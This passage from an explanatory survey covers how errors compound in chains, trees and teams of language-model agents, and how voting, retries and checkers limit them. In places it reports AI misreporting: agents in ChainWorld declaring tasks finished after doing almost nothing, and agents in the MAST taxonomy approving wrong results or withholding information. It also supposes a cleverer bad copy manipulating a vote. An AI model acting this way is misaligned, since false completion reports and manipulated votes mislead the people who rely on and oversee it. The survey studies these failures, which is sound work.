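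Consistency distinguished the models much better than chain length did. Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of tasks succeeded at least once in five runs, but 42% to 86% succeeded all five times.

### Chains of desktop tasks

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, combined existing tests of computer use into 347 chains of two to four tasks. In these tests, an agent sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. A chain counts as complete only if every task in it succeeds. The researchers presented each chain both one task at a time and with all its tasks in one prompt.

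GPT-5.5 had the best result, 31%, with one task at a time. The table compares the share of completed chains with a rough prediction from the product rule. The prediction assumes equal numbers of chains with two, three and four tasks.

| Model | Presentation | Tasks completed | Chains predicted | Chains completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 63% | 27% | 31% |
| | All at once | 49% | 14% | 15% |
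| Claude Opus 4.7 | One at a time | 50% | 15% | 17% |
| | All at once | 32% | 5% | 11% |
| Kimi 2.5 | One at a time | 41% | 9% | 10% |
| | All at once | 23% | 2% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One at a time | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| | All at once | 18% | 1% | 3% |

With one task at a time, the prediction is close for all four models. With all tasks at once, Opus and Kimi completed about twice as many chains as predicted, which suggests that their successes clustered in the easier chains. But these predictions use success rates measured within the chains. If working through a chain makes each task harder, the rates already include that effect, so the comparison can't show it. Wan and colleagues' prediction uses rates from separate tests instead.

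When GPT-5.5 saw all the tasks in a chain at once, it completed 24% of chains with two tasks, 4% with three and 13% with four, so length alone did not determine the results. Some of this variation may be chance, because each agent attempted each chain only once for each way of presenting the tasks.

A language model classified 320 of the failed runs. In 60% of them, the agent produced roughly the right file or output but got a value or the format wrong. When tasks arrived one at a time, agents declared later tasks finished after doing almost nothing in 15% of failures, compared with 1% when they saw all the tasks at the start.

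### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what counts as success and in how a model finds out where it stands.

| Experiment | Errors compared with the product rule | Does every step have to be right? | Where the model finds the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum, without reasoning | Build up faster | Yes | Its own last answer |
| Tower of Hanoi, in one response | Build up faster | Yes | Its own list of moves |
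| Counting symbols | None at first, then sudden collapse | Only the total | Its internal activations |
| ChainWorld | About as predicted | Every task, but not every action | The screen |
| APIFlow-Bench | Build up more slowly | No | Responses from the environment |

Grading has the most direct effect on the measured failure rate. Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed from its first wrong total, even if the model later recovers the right one. A wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi also makes the whole solution invalid. But an agent that sends a badly formed API request can correct it and try again without lowering its score. Tests of single subtasks don't show which mistakes an agent will repair in a longer run.

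Whether an error can persist depends on where each step gets the current state. When the previous answer is the only record of a running total, the next step has to build on that answer even if it is wrong. An agent can check the screen or send another request, and it may learn what went wrong from an error message. This helps only if the environment contains the correct information. An agent that has saved a wrong figure in a file will read the same wrong figure when it reopens the file.

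Serval's ledger shows how much the state can matter when everything else stays the same. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every entry, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, although it had been perfect without the text. In a follow-up, 15 of 20 runs with irrelevant text had a numbering error, but none did when an exact reminder of the last number came before each entry. The reminder came from a program that always had the right number. Ordinary code can also provide such reminders for a simple count in a real system, but no such program exists for most of what an agent has to keep track of.

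## Errors in trees and teams of agents

The branches of a tree usually work without access to one another's material, so a tree can make errors that none of its calls can detect. Suppose that in task A, the company's energy total, two of the nine sites share a boiler house and both report its full cost. Every leaf reads its report correctly and every addition is right, but the total includes the boiler house twice. A single call with all nine reports might have caught the overlap, but in the tree no leaf has both reports, and the nodes above receive only figures.

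### One prompt or five

A model that always completes a task can fail every time when the task is split. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models a junior analyst's task, finding out from public records how often government departments in New Brunswick, Canada, reappoint people. The code had to combine 12 yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate a rate for each department and year, fit a regression and draw a chart. Each model did the task 40 times from a single prompt, writing one program, and 40 times from five prompts, one for each step, writing five programs that ran in sequence.

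Gemini Flash 3 completed all its runs when the task was given in one prompt and none when it was split across five, because the second program always handled a file path incorrectly and the later steps could not start. The split probably created a handover that the task didn't need, since a single program can keep the combined data in memory, whereas separate programs have to save the data and find it again.

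An average failure rate would hide the fact that the same program fails every time. If the other four programs always worked, the average failure rate per program would be 20%, and the product rule would predict that 0.8⁵, or 33%, of runs succeed, when in fact none do. Starting again wouldn't help, but an agent that could read the error message might well correct the path. Cui and Alexander allowed no corrections and acknowledge that agents able to make them may do better.

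A completed run can still give a wrong result. The models' results differed from a human analyst's mainly because of choices in preparing the data, such as how to treat missing values, and these differences carried through to the regression. With five prompts, every run that reached the regression found no significant relationship, as the analyst had. With one prompt, more runs were completed, but a few gave results that a reader could mistake for a significant relationship. The study used only one task, so it doesn't show how common incomplete runs or misleading results are elsewhere.

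### Experiments on factored cognition

Researchers studying factored cognition tested much earlier whether small pieces of work combine into a good result. In Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), people judged structured arguments piece by piece. Someone who sees only one step can tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the argument leaves out something important elsewhere.

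Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried the idea on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3 on books that averaged more than 100,000 words, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A fixed algorithm cut each book into pieces. The model summarised each piece, then summarised groups of typically 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. Each step aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as context. The researchers trained it on summaries written by people and on people's choices between pairs of its summaries.

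For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than summaries written by people.

Raters scored summaries of whole books significantly lower than the model's work on any of the individual subtasks. They compared each subtask's summary only with the text the model had received, so those ratings measured local quality. The rating of a whole book also reflected every omission and mistake from the levels below. A test in which another model used the summaries to answer questions about stories and films fits this pattern. Its answers overlapped more with the reference answers when it used the summaries one level below the top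 (a score of 21.0) than the final one (18.5). Some of this loss is intended, since the final summary has to be shorter.

Other mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model had only that passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Themes are even harder to preserve. If resentment builds through dozens of small details, each may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary, and the calls higher in the tree then can't reconstruct the theme.

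Training the upper levels was difficult because their inputs were the model's own summaries, which changed with every round of training. More training on the lowest level improved the summaries one level up. But training on the whole tree gave no better results than training on just the first group of pieces and the summary that combined them.

The tree did make errors easier to trace, since a reader can follow a doubtful statement from the final summary down to the original passage. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), by Reppert and colleagues at Ought, builds a method on this advantage. A developer finds the step that fails, improves it by splitting it further or adding context, and repeats the process. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions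 about research papers. These gains can't be attributed to splitting alone, because the developers also changed the prompts and added reasoning. But they could target their changes only because they could see which step had failed.

### Models that split their own tasks

In the book experiment, an algorithm decided where to split. In newer systems, the model decides and also writes the instructions for the calls below. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues gave each call only its own sub-problem, without the original question, so the call never saw any instruction left out of that sub-problem. The merging call received the sub-problems and their answers, and its prompt allowed it to fix mistakes it found. It could therefore correct only mistakes that were visible in a sub-problem and its answer.

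Zhang and colleagues built recursive language models, which write code that calls a model on pieces of a long input. They compared GPT-5 alone with a tree of such calls on inputs of about 8,000 to one million tokens. GPT-5's accuracy fell steeply with length, especially when the answer depended on nearly every line or every pair of lines. The tree's accuracy fell more slowly and was consistently higher above about 16,000 tokens. On a task that required labeling the entries in lists of 131,000 tokens and combining the labels, GPT-5 alone scored 44% and the tree scored 56%.

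Deeper trees helped GPT-5 but had mixed effects on the open model Qwen3-Coder. The table shows Qwen3-Coder's scores on four tests and both models' averages.

| Levels of calls | Questions about code | Questions on 1,000 documents | Labelling a list | Pairs in a list | Qwen3-Coder average | GPT-5 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 46 | 44 | 17 | 43 | 56 |
| One | 56 | 45 | 48 | 23 | 43 | 67 |
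| Two | 54 | 68 | 26 | 19 | 42 | 70 |
| Three | 44 | 69 | 32 | 21 | 41 | 71 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to syntax errors. The model often writes code that fails to run, and in a deeper tree the lower-level calls also write code and fail in the same way. They conclude that greater depth makes this model worse on average. However, the average hardly changes, because a large gain on the document questions offsets most of the losses.

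Qwen3-Coder also split tasks too readily, making thousands of calls for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. Models also made errors when returning the answer. Qwen3-Coder misused the marker for a final answer in 16% of the turns collected to train a smaller model. Models also sometimes returned their plan as the answer. These errors can make a run fail even if every call below the top one is correct.

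How a model splits a task can matter more than whether it splits it at all. The next table shows GPT-5.2's scores on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with interdependent sub-problems. In the tree, the top model's hints were to list the sub-problems first, leave all the reasoning to other calls, and verify each answer before using it. When GPT-5.2 worked alone, it received similar hints without the parts about calls.

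| Subject | Alone | Alone with hints | Tree | Tree with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26% | 37% | 6% | 32% |
| Computer science | 40% | 32% | 11% | 46% |
| Chemistry | 37% | 27% | 50% | 52% |
| Logic | 54% | 19% | 87% | 99% |
| Chess | 37% | 30% | 93% | 99% |
| Overall | 39% | 29% | 51% | 66% |

Without hints, the tree did far better than the single model in logic and chess but far worse in mathematics and computer science. The hints removed those losses, but they also required checks, so the better split may not be the only cause. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 did best with hints and no calls, which suggests that the plan helped more there than separate contexts did.

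### Error amplification in teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team and reported that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The revised paper covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Most teams had three or four agents, and a team had the same total token budget as a single agent.

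The original paper defines error amplification as

A = E_team / E_single,

the team's failure probability divided by the single agent's. In the table, the fourth column applies this definition to the success rates in the revised paper, and the last column gives the published values.

| Arrangement | Communication | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Published amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
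| Single agent | None | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | None; a final step combines the outputs | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Each agent with an orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | With an orchestrator and some other agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The published values can't be ratios of these failure rates. A single agent fails 53% of the time, so even a team that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.9. The ratio is also limited by the number of agents. If a team fails whenever at least one of its n agents does, its failure rate is at most n times that of one agent, by the union bound. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives the same limit for agents with independent errors. Under this limit, an amplification of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents.

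The revised paper distinguishes task-level amplification from amplification at the level of the trace, the written record of a run, and presents 17.2 as a trace-level value. That removes the contradiction with the success rates, but the values still fit badly with the study's other results. Kim and colleagues also report that teams whose agents communicate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, and that independent teams made 4.6% more. If centralised teams reduce errors, it is unclear in what sense they amplify them 4.4 times. In the statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on success by itself (p = 0.658). Each arrangement also has the same value on every benchmark, so the measure can't explain why the same kind of team does well on one task and badly on another.

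The 17.2 therefore can't be used as a failure rate or as a multiplier for one. The ranking is more believable, since independent teams had the lowest success rate and no agent in them checked another's work. Agents in centralised teams also had a lower rate of failing to use information from earlier in the run (8.3%) than single agents did (15.8% to 25.2%). Communication caused other failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for which agents communicate with each other.

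### How errors spread and merge

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in one agent's instructions and measured the share of the team that adopted it over time. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. It can spread faster where an agent receives messages from several others, because each repetition is another chance to adopt it. If each message independently has a 20% chance of making the agent adopt the error, three messages have a 49% chance. The agents that repeat the error have no extra evidence for it, so their agreement is a poor reason to believe it. Because the error was planted, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents make errors on their own.

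Merging can also discard a right answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that estimated probabilities. In one case, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, a later agent gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence. A team that aimed for consensus settled near the midpoint of its members' estimates. Task B, the verdict on the drug, avoids some of these problems because each leaf answers before it can read the others' answers.

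### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) sorts failures by kind, whereas Who&When labels where a run failed. Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied logs from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents and reported failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. They used the logs to develop MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement).

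The first version used about 200 runs, and the latest uses 1,642. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from the first version, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists those from the latest by kind of failure.

| Category | Earlier share | Newer share | Most common kinds in the newer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%) |
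| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 21.3% | 23.5% | Approving a wrong result (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often a team fails. The category name "misalignment between agents" can also mislead, because most of the failures under it, including the most common one, can happen to an agent working alone. Only withholding information from another agent (0.8%) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) require a team. Most team failures therefore seem to be ones a single agent could also have, although working in a team may make them more frequent. Testing that would require labeling single agents' failures on the same tasks in the same way.

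A taxonomy can also miss simple technical causes. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first name a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a small Qwen model, formatting errors that left the team without a final answer caused 57% of the failures on a mathematics benchmark and 53% on a general knowledge benchmark. The researchers chose an extreme case, but it shows that a team can fail before any agent starts on the question.

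Several causes can also interact in one run, so a newer taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows more than one label per run. Because it covers only runs that ended with a wrong answer, it can't show which communication failures are usually harmless.

### When splitting raises the failure rate

Let d be the chance that a call splits a task correctly, u the chance of solving one sub-problem, w the number of sub-problems, and m the chance of merging right answers correctly. If failures are independent and no later call repairs a mistake, splitting helps only when

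d × uʷ × m > p,

where p is the success rate of a single call that does the whole task. The table uses invented rates for a task split into four.

| Task | Single call (p) | Split (d) | Each sub-problem (u) | Merge (m) | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 89% |
| Long | 60% | 99% | 95% | 97% | 78% |

On the short task, a single call already succeeds so often that easier sub-problems can't make up for the extra chances to fail. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found the length at which splitting starts to outperform a single call in each of their experiments. In the letter-joining test described earlier, that length dropped to between 10 and 20 words when the prompts contained only examples of other tasks. When models had to replace each word with its length and reverse the list, splitting helped from between five and seven words.

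The formula also assumes that the sub-problems are separate. In Kim and colleagues' tests, centralised teams succeeded 63% of the time on questions for a financial analyst, and single agents 35%. Different agents can look into revenue, costs and competitors at the same time on these questions. On PlanCraft, a benchmark about crafting items in Minecraft, single agents succeeded 57% of the time and the four kinds of team 17% to 35%. Each action in PlanCraft changes the inventory that the next action depends on, so the task is a chain, and dividing it among agents adds messages without making the steps easier.

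Kim and colleagues conclude that teams bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They consider this their best-supported finding, but the threshold is only a rough guide. On office tasks, single agents succeeded 63% of the time, and decentralised teams did slightly better, at 66%. On command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34% of the time, and centralised teams did worse, at 28%. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because a lucky run on a benchmark raises the single agent's score and makes the team look worse by comparison.

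The equal token budgets also put teams at a disadvantage. A centralised team took about 28 turns and a single agent took seven, so the team had far fewer tokens per turn. Teams may do better with larger budgets and newer models, particularly on work that divides cleanly. The team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had such a task. A formal proof consists of many smaller results, and a proof checker can test each one before other agents build on it.

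## Voting, retries and checks

Most nodes have no check as reliable as a proof checker, which almost never accepts a wrong proof. A developer can instead run the same call several times and take the most common answer. If each call fails independently with probability e, the majority of three calls is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 3e² when e is small. So voting in task B cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.12%.

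The failure rate depends on where the vote takes place. Suppose a developer can make 39 calls instead of 13 for task A, the company's energy total. Running the whole tree three times and taking the majority of the three totals lowers the failure rate from 23% to 14%. Running every node three times and passing on only the majority answer lowers it to 1.5%, because each vote can remove an error before the next node uses it. With a vote only at the end, an error at any of the 13 nodes can make a total wrong before the totals are compared.

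### When the vote count is unreliable

These figures assume that ordinary code counts the votes. If the answers are differently worded texts, a model may have to combine them, and that call can fail too. John von Neumann analysed this problem in 1952 for circuits built from unreliable parts. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) describes his majority gate, which takes three yes-or-no values and returns the majority, but returns the opposite with probability ε. The earlier formula for yes-or-no answers gives the gate's failure rate, with e = ε. If each input is independently wrong with probability a, then M = 3a² − 2a³.

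The table shows where the failure rate settles when a correct value passes through many layers of such gates.

| Error rate of each gate | Failure rate after many layers |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16.7% (1/6) | 50% |

Von Neumann showed that reliable computation is possible with gate error rates below 0.73%, by alternating layers that compute with layers that vote. In 1991, Hajek and Weller proved that the exact limit is 1/6 (about 17%) for tree-shaped circuits with three-input gates. At or above that rate, the output is always less reliable than the inputs, and after enough layers it is no better than a coin toss. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to gates with more inputs, and their formula gives limits of 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven.

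Few model calls miscount votes often enough to reach these limits. In practice, the final call's own failures matter more, as they do at the root of task B.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano raised a similar problem for iterated amplification in 2016. Each round of amplification builds a stronger system out of many calls to a weaker one. If one bad call can spoil the result, combining ten calls that are each bad 1% of the time gives a result that is bad about 10% of the time. After a few more rounds, failure is almost certain. Christiano proposed adding a step to each round, called reliability amplification, that lowers the failure rate by more than combining the calls raises it.

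Suppose each round first replaces every call with a majority vote of three, then combines ten of the results. The vote changes the failure rate from e to about 3e², and combining ten results raises it to about 30e². The rate falls from round to round only if it starts below about 1/30, or 3.3%. A rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two, while a rate of 5% rises to 7% and then 13%.

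A plain majority vote doesn't work for questions with many acceptable answers, such as how to design a transit system. In Christiano's scheme, three copies of the system discuss the question, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals they approve of. Suppose each copy is bad independently with a small probability e. Two bad copies would win the vote, but the probability of that is only about 3e². A single bad copy is much more likely, at about 3e. Picking one of the three proposals at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be about e. Voting improves on this only if the good copies recognise good proposals more often than chance.

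Voting may not lower the failure rate when a question has many good answers, because the copies that answer well may not agree with each other. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the 100 at random. Three copies will nearly always give three different answers. Nothing then distinguishes the bad answer from the good ones, so no voting scheme can bring the failure rate below 1%.

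The copies also have to be about equally capable. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the good ones could persuade them to vote for its proposal. Even if it can't, it can cast the deciding vote between the other two proposals and choose one with a flaw that the good copies don't see.

When copies of a model vote on a task with several steps, they also have to agree on a plan that any of them could carry out. Suppose three copies conduct a negotiation, each with its own strategy, and vote on every move. Choosing one copy's opening commits all three to that copy's strategy. If that copy fails later, the others may not know how to continue.

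### MAKER's million steps

The Tower of Hanoi avoids these difficulties because every call can follow the same known strategy, which gives each move one right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the puzzle to test voting on a very long chain. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the call returns the next move and the new position. No call receives the rest of the history, so a long record can't confuse the model.

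MAKER samples answers for a step until one of them has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are more likely to be wrong. If a vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes are for the same answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

The formula is the classic gambler's ruin result. The right answer's lead in votes goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k. The table applies the formula to a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, for a model that gets 99.9% of single moves right.

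| Lead required (k) | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance of any wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically 100% |
| 2 | 1 in 998,000 | 65% |
| 3 | 1 in 997 million | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1 in 996 billion | 0.0001% |

To keep the chance of success over s steps fixed, k has to grow in proportion to ln s, so the number of calls grows as s ln s. With k = 3, the puzzle takes about 3.2 million calls. A chain of a billion steps would need only k = 4 for about the same 0.1% risk.

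Voting becomes much more expensive when each call makes many moves, because two votes count as the same answer only if every move matches. At 99.9% accuracy per move, only about one in 22,000 answers with 10,000 moves would be entirely right.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle once, with k = 3 and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers. All 1,048,575 moves were correct. A single run can't confirm that the risk of failure was 0.1%, but its votes can be used to test whether errors were independent.

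The model's errors weren't entirely independent. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the theory predicts, but step 10,241 took 18 rounds. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this step, the model had mistaken the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. These answers made the same illegal move but gave different new positions, so MAKER counted them as different answers. This split the wrong votes, which made it easier for the right answer to win.

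Meyerson and colleagues also counted collisions, steps where the first two votes were both wrong. They would expect no more than one or two in the whole run if errors were independent. They found many more when they accepted long answers, especially when software also repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of the excess. It also improved average accuracy slightly, but the drop in collisions mattered more because a vote is most likely to fail on steps where errors coincide.

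The result provides little evidence about planning, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, because the prompt supplied the strategy. In a smaller test, they had GPT-4.1-mini split multiplication problems itself and vote on the splits as well as the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But these problems were short and, like the original task, had exact answers.

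*LEAD* (2026) applied the same voting rule, with k = 3, to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of pieces have to swap places along a row. Voting failed on larger puzzles because the model kept choosing the same wrong move at certain hard steps, so more votes did not correct the error. A method that looked ahead before choosing a move did better.

### Steps the model usually gets wrong

A small share of hard steps can make voting harmful. An example is a model that is right 99.9% of the time on 99 steps out of 100, but only 30% of the time on the remaining one, where it usually gives the same wrong answer.

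| Lead required (k) | Ordinary step wrong | Hard step wrong | Average failure rate per step | Error-free chains of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 0.1% | 70% | 0.80% | 27% |
| 3 | One in a billion | 93% | 0.93% | 7% |
| 5 | Practically never | 99% | 0.99% | 1% |

Voting almost eliminates errors on ordinary steps, but it also removes most of the occasional successes on the hard step. With k = 3, the vote would fail about once in 108 steps. A developer who knew only the average failure rate of 0.80% and put it into MAKER's formula would expect one failure in 1.9 million steps.

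*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. The right answer can win without a majority, for example with 40% of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered over many answers. A developer can't work out the share of such questions from the average accuracy of single calls, so they have to run each question several times and see which answer is most common.

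### Different models make the same mistakes

Different models often find the same steps hard, which limits how much using several of them should help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies.

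*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, rather than because the models are alike. Shared errors affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people had given. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in these two studies.

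| Task | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researchers knew which one was best only after grading the answers. But the vote would have done far better if models with the same accuracies had made independent errors. Kohli calculated that it would then have been right about 94% of the time on the first set of sentence pairs. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so errors may coincide less often on clearer tasks.

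A common way to express this loss is the effective number of votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In Kohli's first set, ρ was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 2.6. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the same formula for repeated attempts by one model at competition mathematics. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and telling each attempt to use a different strategy did not solve the problem.

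The formula is a useful warning, but it can't predict how often a vote fails, because the same average correlation is compatible with different numbers of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that if β is the share of such questions, a method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of all questions. Among 67 models, β was 5.2% on a set of 330 mathematics problems, over twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and since software compared the answers with a reference, some of the 17 may reflect faulty references or unusual formatting. The limit doesn't apply to a call that writes a new answer from parts of the old ones.

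Shared failures can also cancel the benefit of a better arrangement. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters in three groups, the same arrangement as in task B, the verdict on the drug. Each group can pass on either its majority answer or its exact vote count. If voters failed independently 2% of the time and code did all the counting, passing on counts instead of majority answers would cut wrong verdicts from one in 240,000 runs, the figure given earlier, to one in 2.7 million. But if something such as a misleading definition gave every voter a 70% chance of failing in 1% of runs, both arrangements would fail in about 0.9% of runs.

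### Checkers

A vote can't save a right answer that is in the minority, but a checker that judges each answer separately can. It makes two kinds of mistake. A false alarm rejects a right answer, and a miss accepts a wrong one. *Odds Law* (2026) defines a simple system that samples answers until one passes the check, and gives no answer after a set number of rejections. If the model fails at rate e, and the checker has a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

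e × m / (e × m + (1 − e) × (1 − f)).

The judge in the earlier example missed 10% of failures and rejected 3% of good outputs. Using it as a checker would lower a 2% failure rate to 0.21%. It would reject 4.7% of answers, so each accepted answer would take about 2.1 calls on average, including checks, compared with three for a majority vote.

The next table adds a hard step, where the model is wrong 70% of the time and always in the same way. It assumes unlimited retries.

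| Method | Wrong on ordinary steps | Wrong on hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 2% | 70% |
| Majority of three | 0.12% | 78% |
| First to lead by three votes | 0.0008% | 93% |
| Checker that misses 10% of errors | 0.21% | 19% |
| Checker that misses 10% on ordinary steps and 70% on hard ones | 0.21% | 63% |

Voting works better than the checker on ordinary steps but worse on hard ones. The checker loses most of its advantage on hard steps if it also makes more errors on them, which is likely when it is similar to the model it checks. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company as the grader.

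Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so individually at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, they will both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent. This can rise to 5% if the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

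Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than one from a different family.

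Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. This check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are then consistent.

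Votes and checks can also work together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) has a model compare the evidence for each branch where lines of reasoning diverge, instead of only counting how many agents reached each answer. A test that runs the code or looks up the original record may be even more useful, because it gives the system information that none of the models had.

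### Retries and saved results

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing more retries reduces the chance of ending up with no accepted answer but doesn't make accepted answers more reliable. With the judge from the example, 4.7% of ordinary steps get no accepted answer with a limit of one attempt, 0.2% with two and 0.01% with three. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is 0.21% in all three cases.

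Retries can take far fewer calls if the system keeps the steps it has already completed. Suppose a chain has 100 steps that each fail 2% of the time. If a perfect checker examines only the final result and the system starts again after every failure, getting an error-free run takes about 754 calls on average. If the checker examines every step and the system repeats only the failed ones, it takes about 102.

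With an imperfect checker, a saved result can be wrong. Liu and colleagues calculate that a chain of N steps has at least a

[(1 − ρᴿ) × (1 − α)]ᴺ

chance of finishing with every saved result correct. Here R is the maximum number of attempts per step, ρ is now the highest chance that an attempt is rejected, and α is the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong. Both limits apply to steps whose earlier results are all correct. For 100 ordinary steps, the judge from the example and three attempts per step, the formula gives 80%, up from 13% without checks. Unlimited retries would raise this only to 81%. Reaching 95% would require a checker that misses about 2.4% of errors instead of 10%.

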